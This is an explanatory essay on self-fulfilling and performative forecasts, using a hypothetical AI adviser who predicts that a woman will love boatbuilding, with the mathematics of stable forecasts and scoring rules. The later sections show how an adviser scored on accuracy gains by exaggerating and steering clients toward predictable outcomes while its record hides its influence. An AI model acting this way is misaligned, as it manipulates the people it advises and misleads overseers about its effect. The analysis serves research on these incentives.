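# When an adviser's forecast causes the preference it predicts

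## How announcing a preference can help to produce it

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true at least partly because somebody announced it. Familiar examples are a rumour that brings down a bank and a low credit score that pushes its holder into default. A forecast about one person's tastes can also be self-fulfilling. If an adviser tells a woman that she will come to love some pursuit, hearing this may help to make her love it. If she does come to love it, the adviser may have known her well, or the forecast may only have influenced her.

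Ana is 45 and no longer needs paid work. She asks an AI adviser what she might do with her days, and it tells her that she will come to love building wooden boats. She had never considered it, but she tries it and loves it. The adviser may have recognized something that was already true of Ana, such as her patience with slow manual work, or it may have correctly predicted how hearing the forecast would affect her.

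### From Merton's bank to Ana's boats

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Such a prophecy starts from "a false definition of the situation", and people make the false belief true by acting on it. Merton's example is an invented bank in 1932, the Last National, which is solvent and holds much of its money in liquid form. One Wednesday a rumour of insolvency goes round. Depositors queue to take their money out, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank soon becomes insolvent. It troubled Merton that whoever spread the rumour could then cite the failure as proof of having been right, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

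Ana's case would not count on Merton's wording because it lacks the false belief. Her adviser may have believed only truths. It predicted that she would love boatbuilding after hearing the forecast, it told her so, and she did. Later writers have loosened the wording. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, require only that someone rely on the prediction and that this reliance bring about the outcome. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, writes of "false or arbitrary" beliefs. A belief is arbitrary if a different one would have created a different reality. If the adviser could have predicted that Ana would love beekeeping and been right about that too, its choice of boatbuilding was arbitrary in Biggs's sense, though it never told her anything false.

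Biggs adds the condition that at least one person involved mistakenly thinks the belief merely reflected the facts. Ana would meet this condition if she told her friends that the adviser had simply seen what she was like. King and Mertens reasonably leave it out of their definition, because the forecast would have encouraged Ana even if she knew it was doing so.

A forecast can also cause a preference that would have arisen without it. King and Mertens call a prophecy transformative if the outcome would not have happened without it, and operative if it produced an outcome that would otherwise have come about some other way. Suppose Ana's neighbour builds boats and would have got her involved by the following summer. The adviser's forecast still caused her preference, just as a careless bonfire still causes a forest fire when lightning was about to start one.

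A forecast can also turn out false because somebody announced it. Merton mentions this in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called self-defeating. Ana might resent being so predictable and give up boats to prove the forecast wrong. Or being told she will love boats might lead her to expect too much, so that a cold shed in February disappoints her. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, a recent philosophical account, argues that both kinds of forecast arise because people who believe a prediction change their behaviour to get what they want, which can make the prediction true or false. Machine-learning researchers study the two together as performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) describes as the influence of predictions on their own targets.

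A forecast's influence depends on who makes it. Van Basshuysen observes in *Performative Power in Science* that a warning of bank failure has little power when few people hear it and fewer believe it, but the same warning may have a great deal when it comes from respected economists. An AI adviser that has already been right about Ana several times has similar credibility with her. Its record makes her more willing to believe its next forecast, and her belief makes that forecast more likely to come true and add to the record.

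### What "she will love it" can be about

The forecast could be about at least four things. Ana may choose boatbuilding, meaning that she signs up and keeps attending. She may enjoy it, meaning that the hours in the workshop feel good. She may endorse it, meaning that on later reflection she is glad she took it up and wants to continue. And it may be good for her, meaning that her life goes better than it would have without it.

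Continuing an activity, enjoying it, endorsing it and benefiting from it often go together, but a forecast can bring about one without the others. Ana could keep going to a workshop that bores her because she has paid for the timber. She could enjoy every afternoon there and later wish she had spent them with her father while he was alive. She could firmly endorse her choice while the work ruins her back and uses up her savings. Philosophers dispute whether such endorsement settles what is good for her. On any view, Ana's attendance alone is weak evidence for an adviser's forecast that she would love the workshop.

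One large trial suggests that people can readily follow advice without gaining lasting benefit from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trial in which 2,302 people in Britain talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving GPT-4o access to a person's details raised the rate within the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%. Yet the advice groups had no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group.

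The trial tested advice rather than forecasts, and it relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Well over half of the hobby group also reported following advice, which suggests that people use the phrase loosely. Well-being over a few weeks is also only part of what is good for a person. Still, the conversations changed what people reported doing, and the researchers found no matching benefit.

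Talk can also shift something close to endorsement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) re-examines a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and later a larger online sample, spent four days on exercises about their career goals. Some did the exercises in conversation with a GPT-4o agent and others in a plain journaling interface. Those who talked to the agent ended less committed to their career plans. Four days of reflection is too short for anyone to have learned much about how the career itself feels.

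### Five routes from the announcement to the preference

The adviser's forecast can lead Ana to love boats in at least five ways, and several can operate at once. The simplest is that it prompts her to try boatbuilding. She had never thought of boats, so without the forecast she might never have found out that she liked them. A leaflet about boatbuilding could have had the same effect.

Expectation can also change the experience itself. Because Ana expects to love the work, she notices the smell of the cedar and treats the splinters as minor. Food researchers call this the affective expectation model. *A Conceptual Framework for Multi-Dimensional Measurements of Food Related Pleasure* summarises it as the idea that the more people expect to like a food, the more they like it when they eat it. *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*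 reports an experiment in which people who liked spicy food and people who strongly disliked it tasted the same hot sauce after cues about how spicy it would be. Positive expectations altered the intensity of the experience, and negative ones reduced the pleasure.

Expectation may make a middling afternoon in the workshop more pleasant for Ana, but it probably cannot make her enjoy one she hates. In *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, people who had read a badly misleading label rated a food's pleasantness at 6.71 on average before tasting and 2.51 afterwards. With a label that matched the food, the average rating after tasting was 2.95. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and marks the exam generously. Similarly, Ana's afternoons may feel the same as they would have without the forecast, and she may just rate them more kindly.

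Third, Ana may start to think of herself as someone who makes things with her hands, and this may lead to an interest in boats. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, found that an online advertisement can act as a label when people recognise that the marketer has inferred something about them from their behaviour. Ohio State's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* describes one of the experiments, in which people who saw such an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product were more likely than others to give to an environmental cause. Targeting by age or gender, rather than behaviour, did not produce this effect. A forecast that Ana knows is based on her own messages and habits would also be an inference from behaviour.

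*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) reviews a study closer to Ana's case, in which French (2018) found that career recommendations based on women's whole Facebook history influenced how the women saw themselves. Petro's own experiment, with 120 people, gave some support to the idea that unflattering personalised advertisements also change self-image, but only temporarily, and Ana's endorsement would have to last much longer.

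Ana may also work harder because she expects to come to love the work. She sticks with the tedious months of planing and sanding, gets good at it, and comes to love what she is good at. Gielnik, Spitzmuller and colleagues (2015), in *I put in effort, therefore I am passionate*, followed 54 entrepreneurs over eight weeks and found that effort predicted changes in their passion for the venture. In a laboratory experiment with 136 people, effort raised passion through the progress it produced, and the effect depended on free choice. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who were given a goal instead of choosing one never gained passion, even with good feedback. If an adviser's confident forecast sounds to Ana like an assignment, her effort may do nothing for her love of boats.

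Finally, other people may treat Ana differently. Her brother buys her a set of chisels, and her friends introduce her as the boatbuilder. Petro cites experiments from the late 1970s by Mark Snyder and colleagues in which people adjusted to the feedback they got from others and ended up confirming what those others already believed about them. A well-known 1968 study of teachers' expectations tested for the same mechanism in a school.

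### Detecting a fit or producing one

The adviser either detected an existing fit between Ana and boatbuilding or produced the endorsement that later confirmed its forecast. Biggs describes both causal sequences for a teacher and a student, and tells them apart by asking what would have happened if the teacher had believed something else. If the fit already existed, Ana would have loved boats even after a forecast that they would bore her, provided she still ended up building one. If the forecast produced her endorsement, a forecast of boredom would have left her bored. Both processes can also operate together, and probably often do.

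The readings differ in the silent baseline, which is the chance that she would come to love the path if nobody announced a forecast. Suppose two advisers each tell 100 people like Ana that they will love boatbuilding, and 80 people in each group do. Without a forecast, 75 of the first adviser's group would have come to love it, but only 20 of the second's. The second adviser's forecasts had a much larger effect, yet the two advisers have identical records of accuracy, because such a record compares forecasts with what happened and leaves out what would have happened without them. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* makes the general point that the notion of an accurate prediction becomes ambiguous once predictions influence outcomes.

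An adviser can have a good record even if it knows nothing. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots from software that, because of a bug, produces them more or less at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. More officers record more crime there, so the predictions look good and she never suspects the bug. Another captain leaves patrol levels as they were, sees the predictions miss, and starts asking questions. A third sends officers away from the hotspots, which makes the predictions self-defeating, and she too notices that something is wrong. An adviser that picked pursuits at random could build up a good record in the same way as the first captain's software, if its clients were suggestible enough. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling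 prophecies*, show a version of this problem in medicine, where doctors' use of a prediction model can harm a group of patients while the worse outcomes leave the model's predictive performance intact.

To find out what people would prefer without a forecast, someone has to change the forecast or withhold it. Merton thought that such changes sometimes happen in history without anyone planning a test. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. In industries where the unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, because exclusion had been causing the behavior used to justify it.

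Biggs describes a cleaner comparison from pain research. Patients on an intravenous drip receive a painkiller, but only some know it, and the difference in pain between the two groups measures the effect of belief. The equivalent for boats would be to write the forecast down, keep it from the person, and get her into a workshop some other way, such as through a friend's invitation. Without the invitation, she might never encounter boats and so never come to love them, however well they would have suited her. A low rate of interest among people who hear no forecast may therefore show only that they would never have thought of boats. An adviser whose forecast only led Ana to try boats may still have found out something true about her.

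King and Mertens likewise suggest using control groups to expose self-fulfilling forecasts. But people often want a forecast before anyone can run a controlled trial, and their only check may then be how often earlier forecasts came true.

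## The mathematics of forecasts that change their target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey, he reasoned that a forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society and set them apart from predictions of natural events.

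He compared it to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will follow him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Ana's adviser seems to face a similar regress. Suppose it privately puts her chance of coming to love boatbuilding at 30%. If telling her this raises her chance to 38%, the forecast was too low. If it announces 38% instead, her chance rises again.

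### Why a correct public forecast usually exists

Two replies to this kind of pessimism appeared a generation later. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The predictability of social events*, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster does not publish them. They studied a commodity whose suppliers base their expectations partly on the announced price P. The market price p depends on those expectations, so p is a function of the announcement, p = R(P). In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind.

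All three economists wanted to know whether some announcement equals the outcome it leads to. They proved that one exists if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the announcement, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Their proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but ordinary calculus is enough when the announcement is a single number.

Let f be the forecast that Ana hears, and let p(f) be her chance of coming to love boats after hearing it. Both lie between 0 and 1. When f = 0, the difference p(f) − f is p(0), which cannot be negative. When f = 1, it is p(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If p is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for some f from 0 to 1. At that point p(f) = f, so the forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is correct once its own effect is counted.

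The argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and Ana's chance on the vertical axis. The two are equal on the diagonal, so a forecast is self-consistent where her response curve meets that line. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it is continuous, it must meet the diagonal at least once.

So a forecast can influence what it predicts and still be correct, contrary to what Morgenstern thought. But the proof doesn't show how to find a correct forecast, and there may be more than one.

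### The contrarian

The proof fails if the adviser can only answer yes or no. Suppose Ana hates being predictable. If the adviser tells her that she will love boats, she won't, and if it tells her that she won't, she will, so either announcement is wrong. The adviser may still know exactly how she will respond. It can tell her that she will love boats and correctly write "she won't" in a sealed envelope.

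This gap in the proof caused a dispute decades later. Simon (1997) returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*, and in 1998 the physicist John Barrow complained in a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. Barrow is right about a yes-or-no forecast, but the adviser can also forecast a probability, which can vary continuously. If Ana's probability of loving boats falls steadily as the forecast f rises, so that p(f) = 1 − f, then a forecast of 50% is correct.

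Announcing a chance does not help if Ana reacts to a sharp threshold. Suppose she loves boats after any forecast below 50% and dislikes them after any forecast of 50% or more. Her response curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast matches the result. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last error will alternate forever between announcing 1 and announcing 0. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this kind of example in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the machine-learning field of that name.

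Only a downward jump can rule out a self-consistent forecast. If a higher forecast never lowers Ana's chance, a self-consistent forecast exists even when her response has jumps. Purely self-fulfilling forecasts therefore avoid the contrarian's problem, and the difficulty Morgenstern described arises only when people react against a forecast or when others act to prevent the outcome it predicts. Schools deliberately try to prevent predicted outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed cut-off, so a small difference in the prediction can make a large difference to the student.

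Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing announcements partly at random. For example, an adviser could tell 50 of 100 contrarians with Ana's threshold that their chance of coming to love boats is 49%, and tell the other 50 that it is 51%. Everyone in the 49% group would come to love boats, and nobody in the 51% group would. The average forecast would be 50%, which matches the share of all 100 people who come to love boats. Anyone who checked the two groups separately would see that both forecasts were badly wrong, but a check that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same would not detect the error. Perdomo shows that learning algorithms can find forecasts that pass a fixed collection of such checks, however people respond to the forecasts, using only observed outcomes. The result is powerful, but the contrarians in this example would learn almost nothing from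 their forecasts.

### An adviser that corrects its mistakes

Return to the Ana who is open to suggestion, and suppose her response curve is

p(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f

Her chance of loving boats is 20% if the adviser tells her she has no chance of loving them, and it rises by six points for every ten points in the forecast, reaching 80% if the adviser tells her she is certain to love them. Her silent baseline, which is her chance if the adviser says nothing, is 30%. This relationship doesn't determine the baseline, because hearing nothing is different from hearing any particular forecast. A forecast of about 17% would also leave her chance at 30%, while a lower one would reduce it and a higher one would raise it.

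The self-consistent forecast satisfies f = 0.2 + 0.6f, so 0.4f = 0.2 and f = 0.5. If the adviser tells Ana she has a 50% chance of coming to love boats, her chance will be 50%.

The adviser does not need to know the curve to get there. Suppose it advises one large group of people like Ana after another. It tells the first group the silent baseline, 30%, and 38% of them come to love boats. It tells the second group 38%, and 42.8% do. It tells the third group 42.8%, and 45.7% do. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%, so after ten rounds the forecast is within about a tenth of a percentage point of it.

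By then the adviser is perfectly calibrated, so among the people it gives a 50% chance of coming to love boats, 50% do. Only 30% would have without a forecast. The forecast therefore caused the other 20 percentage points, but the adviser's record doesn't show this. The adviser didn't have to intend any influence. It made an honest first estimate, compared it with what happened and corrected the error, as any careful forecaster would.

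The correct forecast also depends on how much people trust the adviser. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is getting the private prediction right. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to calculate the right public prediction, a forecaster must know the whole response to it, including how far people will believe it. Suppose half the people like Ana ignore the adviser and stay at their baseline of 0.3. The response curve for the whole group becomes 0.25 + 0.3f, and the self-consistent forecast drops from 50% to about 36%. If the adviser's good record then convinces the doubters, the correct forecast returns to 50%, even though nothing about boats or these people's patience has changed.

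Repeated correction partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection, since an adviser can learn the right number without working out why it is right. But its accuracy is then weaker evidence that it understands Ana. In Palacio-Vera's model, people decide whether to do something based on what they expect others to do. If they all copy what they expect of the others, as depositors do in a bank run, and fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast can be possible even where a correct private one is not. Similarly, an adviser with very suggestible clients may be right about what they will love after hearing its forecast, even if it has no idea what they would have loved otherwise.

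### Two opposite forecasts that are both accurate

On the straight curve only one forecast is self-consistent, so an adviser that cares about accuracy has no choice to make. Now suppose Ana's response is S-shaped:

p(f) = 0.1 + 0.8(3f² − 2f³)

Ana's chance still rises with the forecast, from 10% when the adviser rules boats out to 90% when it calls them a certainty. But a small change in the forecast affects her chance much more in the middle of the range than near the ends. She might treat forecasts of 5% and 10% alike as a no, but see boats as doubtful at 45% and promising at 55%.

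Setting p(f) = f and rearranging gives

1.6f³ − 2.4f² + f − 0.1 = 0

which factorises into (f − 0.5)(1.6f² − 1.6f + 0.2) = 0. There are three solutions, at 0.5 and at about 0.15 and 0.85.

Which solution an adviser reaches depends on the slope of the curve, which is 4.8f(1 − f). At the two outer solutions the slope is 0.6, so an error of ten points in the forecast changes the outcome by only about six, and repeated correction closes the gap. At 0.5 the slope is 1.2, so errors grow. A forecast of 50% is correct, but an adviser that starts slightly above or below it drifts away. If an adviser starts by telling people 40%, 38% of them come to love boats. It then announces 38% and gets 36%, then 34%, and continues down towards 15%. An adviser that starts at 60% moves to 62%, then 64%, then 66%, and continues up towards 85%.

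The first adviser ends up telling Ana "you will probably dislike it", and the second tells her "you will probably love it". Both forecasts are accurate, because about 15 of every 100 people who hear the low forecast come to love boats, and about 85 who hear the high one do. If 30 would have done so without a forecast, the low forecast lowers the number by 15 and the high one raises it by 55. The two advisers could have the same data, method and concern for accuracy and differ only in their first guess, so each forecast is arbitrary in Biggs's sense.

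Ana cannot choose between the advisers by comparing their records. Even a single adviser that knew the whole curve could not use accuracy to decide which of the two forecasts to give her, and so whether to encourage her or put her off. Accuracy does rule out telling her 70%, because about 73% of people like her would then come to love boats.

### Performative prediction

The 1954 arguments concern one forecast of one number. Machine-learning systems make a separate prediction for each of many people, based on data about that person. Perdomo and colleagues extended the theory to this setting. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, therefore charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

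The symbol θ stands for the settings of a predictive model, which determine the forecast that each kind of person receives. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of people and outcomes that results once someone uses the model. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. In Ana's case, θ is just the forecast f, and D(f) assigns probability p(f) to the outcome "loves boats".

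The performative risk of a model is its average error on the outcomes that follow from its own use:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z stands for a person and her outcome, and ℓ is a loss function, which measures how bad each error is. A common choice is the squared error. If the adviser tells Ana 0.8 and she comes to love boats, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. If she does not, the squared error is 0.64. On the straight curve, the average squared error for a forecast f is 0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f².

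| Forecast Ana hears | Her chance of coming to love boats | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the outcomes that resulted from using it. For Ana, this is the self-consistent forecast. If the adviser tells many people 50% and half of them come to love boats, its records give it no reason to announce a different number. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that come back never give a reason to change the model. The word "stable" can mislead, because the forecast of 50% on the S-shaped curve also counts as performatively stable. It is correct when announced, but an adviser that missed it slightly would drift further away.

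A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the outcomes it would bring about. On the straight curve, the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, and the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 is the worst. A forecast of 0.5 leaves Ana with a 50% chance of loving boats, which makes her outcome as hard to predict as possible. A forecast of 1 exaggerates, since her chance is then 80%, but it makes her more predictable, which lowers the expected error by more than the exaggeration raises it. A forecast of 0 works equally well. On the S-shaped curve, two opposite forecasts, at about 3% and 97%, also tie exactly for the lowest error.

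The optimal forecast is this extreme only when people respond strongly. If the response curve is a straight line with a slope above one half, as Ana's is, the error is lowest at one end of the forecast range. Perdomo and colleagues work through a weaker case using a biased coin, which can be translated into two kinds of client. Suppose that when the adviser tells everyone 50%, patient people have a 60% chance of coming to love boats and impatient people have a 40% chance, and that each ten points added to a forecast adds three points to the outcome. The stable model's forecast for patient people is 64%, and 64% of them do come to love boats. The optimal model has the smallest average error but still overstates their chance, with a forecast of 75% when only 67.5% come to love boats.

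Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the outcomes that already occur, and steering, which means moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Suppose the adviser has been telling people like Ana that they have a 50% chance of coming to love boats, and considers telling them 100%. Half of the people in its existing records came to love boats, so on those records the change would double the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. But once the adviser announces 100%, the share who come to love boats rises to 80% and the error falls to 0.2. All of the improvement comes from steering, and the adviser could not have found it in its old records.

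### When correction settles down

Developers commonly deal with shifting data by retraining, which means refitting the model to the latest outcomes and putting it back into use. The adviser that moved from 0.3 to 0.38 to 0.428 was doing this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how far outcomes can move when the model changes a little. The number γ measures how sharply the loss function curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

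For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and for Ana, ε is the steepest slope of her response curve. The condition is then that this slope stays below 1 in absolute value. The straight curve has a slope of 0.6 everywhere, which is why each round left 60% of the distance. The S-shaped curve is steeper than 1 in the middle, so the theorem does not apply to it, and an adviser can end at 15% or 85% depending on where it starts.

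A mild contrarian also satisfies the condition. If Ana's curve were 0.8 − 0.6f, the adviser's forecasts would alternate above and below 0.5, moving from 0.3 to 0.62 to 0.43 to 0.54, but they would still converge to 0.5. When Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining on data from loan applicants, the model settled within a few rounds if the applicants responded weakly and failed to settle if they responded strongly.

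They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when responses are weak. This guarantee is not much use for people as suggestible as Ana. For her straight curve, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.6 on the gap between the stable forecast and the optimal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap is 0.5.

In a later paper, Perdomo is more pessimistic about the value of calibration. He proves that forecasts which pass a suitable set of calibration checks are also performatively stable, then constructs a case in which such forecasts have almost the highest performative risk possible. In his example, the probability of the outcome is always within one percentage point of the forecast, on the side nearer to 50%. The calibrated forecaster announces about 50% for everyone and explains none of the variation in outcomes, while a forecaster who announced 0 or 1 would be right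 99% of the time. Perdomo also notes that a calibrated forecaster's outcomes look just as they would if the forecasts had no influence, so someone who saw only the data might conclude that the forecaster was simply very good at predicting.

### What the models leave out

Research on performative prediction has grown quickly since 2020, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on it. The basic theory assumes that the same model always has the same effect, which is unrealistic for an adviser whose clients trust it more with every success. Other researchers have relaxed several of the original assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe models with competing forecasters, effects that build up over time, and people who lose trust after inaccurate predictions.

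Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power, a measure of the influence that accuracy records miss, as the largest average change that a firm could cause in people by altering its algorithm. If Ana's adviser has made no forecast yet, the largest change it can cause on the straight curve is to raise her chance of loving boats from 30% to 80%, by telling her that she is certain to love them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in a simple model of a market, firms have more of this power when they can personalise their predictions, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. Morgenstern had already noticed that a monopoly forecast has a different effect from several competing ones. Ana may therefore be safer with several advisers who disagree, although people who enjoy their adviser's company may not look for others.

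All this work takes as given the response curve, which would have to be measured from data. Even a well-measured curve would not explain why people respond as they do. Ana's chance might rise with the forecast because a confident forecast gets her into a workshop, where she discovers she really likes it. Or it might rise because a confident forecast leads her to rate dull afternoons more generously. Both cases could have the same curve, and so the same stable and optimal forecasts.

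The curve itself may also change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that their framework does not adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people changes the categories themselves. If an adviser told thousands of middle-aged people that they were makers at heart, being a maker might come to mean something different, and later clients might respond differently to hearing it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes researchers more broadly for treating performativity as a technical problem and looking for an equilibrium, when they should expect institutions to keep managing its effects. This criticism seems fair for an adviser with many clients, since an equilibrium could simply mean that the adviser no longer notices its own influence.

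The mathematics also does not show whether the outcome is good. Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to performativity distinguished by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. One is to welcome it as a possible means to better outcomes, and the other is to try to model people's reactions and cancel them out. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because forecasters who use their predictions to improve the world may lose their credibility, and those who cancel every effect may give up benefits.

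A designer can build a preference for some outcomes into the loss function. Perdomo gives the example of a loss that is lower when the desired outcome happens, whatever the forecast was. If the desired outcome is that Ana loves boats, an adviser using this loss and facing the S-shaped curve would tell her that she is certain to love them. A designer worried about her back and her savings could choose a loss that favoured the low forecast, and the same theorems would apply.

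## What an adviser rewarded for accuracy has reason to say

A designer who doesn't want to build a preference into the loss function could reward the adviser for accuracy alone. This is neutral for weather forecasts, but an adviser whose forecasts influence people can score better by exaggerating.

### Why squared error rewards honesty about rain

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared error used in the previous section, so a lower score is better. Suppose the chance of rain is q and a forecaster announces f. The squared error is (1 − f)² if it rains and f² if it stays dry, so on average it is

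q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (f − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance of rain. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the weather is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the chance of rain is 50%, and is zero when rain is certain or impossible. The forecaster can't change the weather, so they can improve the expected score only by bringing f closer to q. If the chance of rain is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.70 for a forecast of 100%.

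A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest forecast, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. These properties encourage honesty on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most work on scoring rules makes it without saying so.

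### Why the same rule rewards exaggeration to Ana

When the forecast influences Ana, the fixed chance q becomes her response curve, p(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f. The average squared error from the previous section then splits into the same two parts:

0.2 + 0.2f − 0.2f² = (f − p(f))² + p(f)(1 − p(f))

The split explains why the penalty is 0.25 for the honest forecast of 50% but only 0.20 for a forecast of 100%. Announcing 100% adds 0.04 for exaggerating by 20 points, but it also makes Ana more predictable, which lowers the second term from 0.25 to 0.16. A forecast of 0% lowers the penalty by the same amount.

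An adviser that wants the best score is therefore indifferent between making Ana love boats and putting her off them. This tie depends on the exact numbers. For a forecast of 0% or 100%, the expected squared error is the chance that the forecast fails. If Ana's curve were 0.25 + 0.6f, a forecast of 100% would fail 15% of the time and a forecast of 0% would fail 25% of the time, so the adviser would encourage her. If the curve were 0.15 + 0.6f, the failure rates would be reversed and the adviser would discourage her. The adviser's choice doesn't depend on her silent baseline or on how boatbuilding would affect her life.

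The best-scoring forecast is less exaggerated for people who are less suggestible. If the response curve is a straight line with slope a between zero and one half, that forecast is (1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times as far from 50% as the self-consistent one, unless that would take it past 0% or 100%. For example, if the slope is 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast is 70%, the adviser scores best by announcing 72.5%, which makes the true chance 70.25%. Few clients would notice or mind an error of 2.25 percentage points.

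### Whether a better scoring rule would help

The Brier score is only one of many proper scoring rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines whether another might work better, counting a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent.

For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response curves where an honest forecast doesn't score best, even curves with only one self-consistent forecast. The proof uses a client so suggestible that almost any forecast nearly comes true. Nearly all forecasts are then close to honest, but some score better than others, with confident forecasts scoring best under the Brier score.

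Such failures are also typical. If smooth response curves were drawn at random, then under mild conditions the probability that a best-scoring forecast was also self-consistent would be zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. With two outcomes and the Brier score, a self-consistent forecast can score best only if the response curve is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. Ana's self-consistent forecast is exactly 50%, but it would score best only if her curve had a slope below one half there.

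Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the exaggeration. For two outcomes under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the slope of the response curve times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the client who hears 72.5%, the limit is 2.25 points, which is exactly the error. For Ana, the limit is 30 points and the actual error is 20.

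When there are only two outcomes and the designer knows the steepest possible slope, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But these rules penalize mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others, and the researchers prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained this way might learn very little about the probabilities where mistakes are penalized lightly.

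When several forecasts are self-consistent, even these rules give the adviser a reason to prefer one of them. On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, the rule used in the proof would favour the forecast near 85%, and its mirror image would favour the one near 15%. The designer's choice of rule would therefore strongly affect whether Ana takes up boats.

If there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This limit applies to Ana because she has three possible outcomes. She might love boats, hate them or feel nothing much about them.

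To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions with five outcomes each and looked for the forecast that scored best under the Brier score. The calculation finished for 948 of them. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the true probabilities, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. The random functions were not based on data about people, so these figures show that sizeable errors are common mathematically but are little evidence of how suggestible people are.

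### Scoring the error alone

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability by scoring only the first term, (f − p(f))². A single outcome can't reveal it, since Ana either comes to love boats or she doesn't. But suppose the adviser gives the same forecast f to n similar people, and a share s of them come to love boats. Then

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals the first term on average. The subtracted part corrects for luck. If the adviser tells 100 people that they are certain to love boats and 80 do, it gets an error of about 0.038. An honest forecast of 50% gets an expected error of zero, so exaggeration no longer pays.

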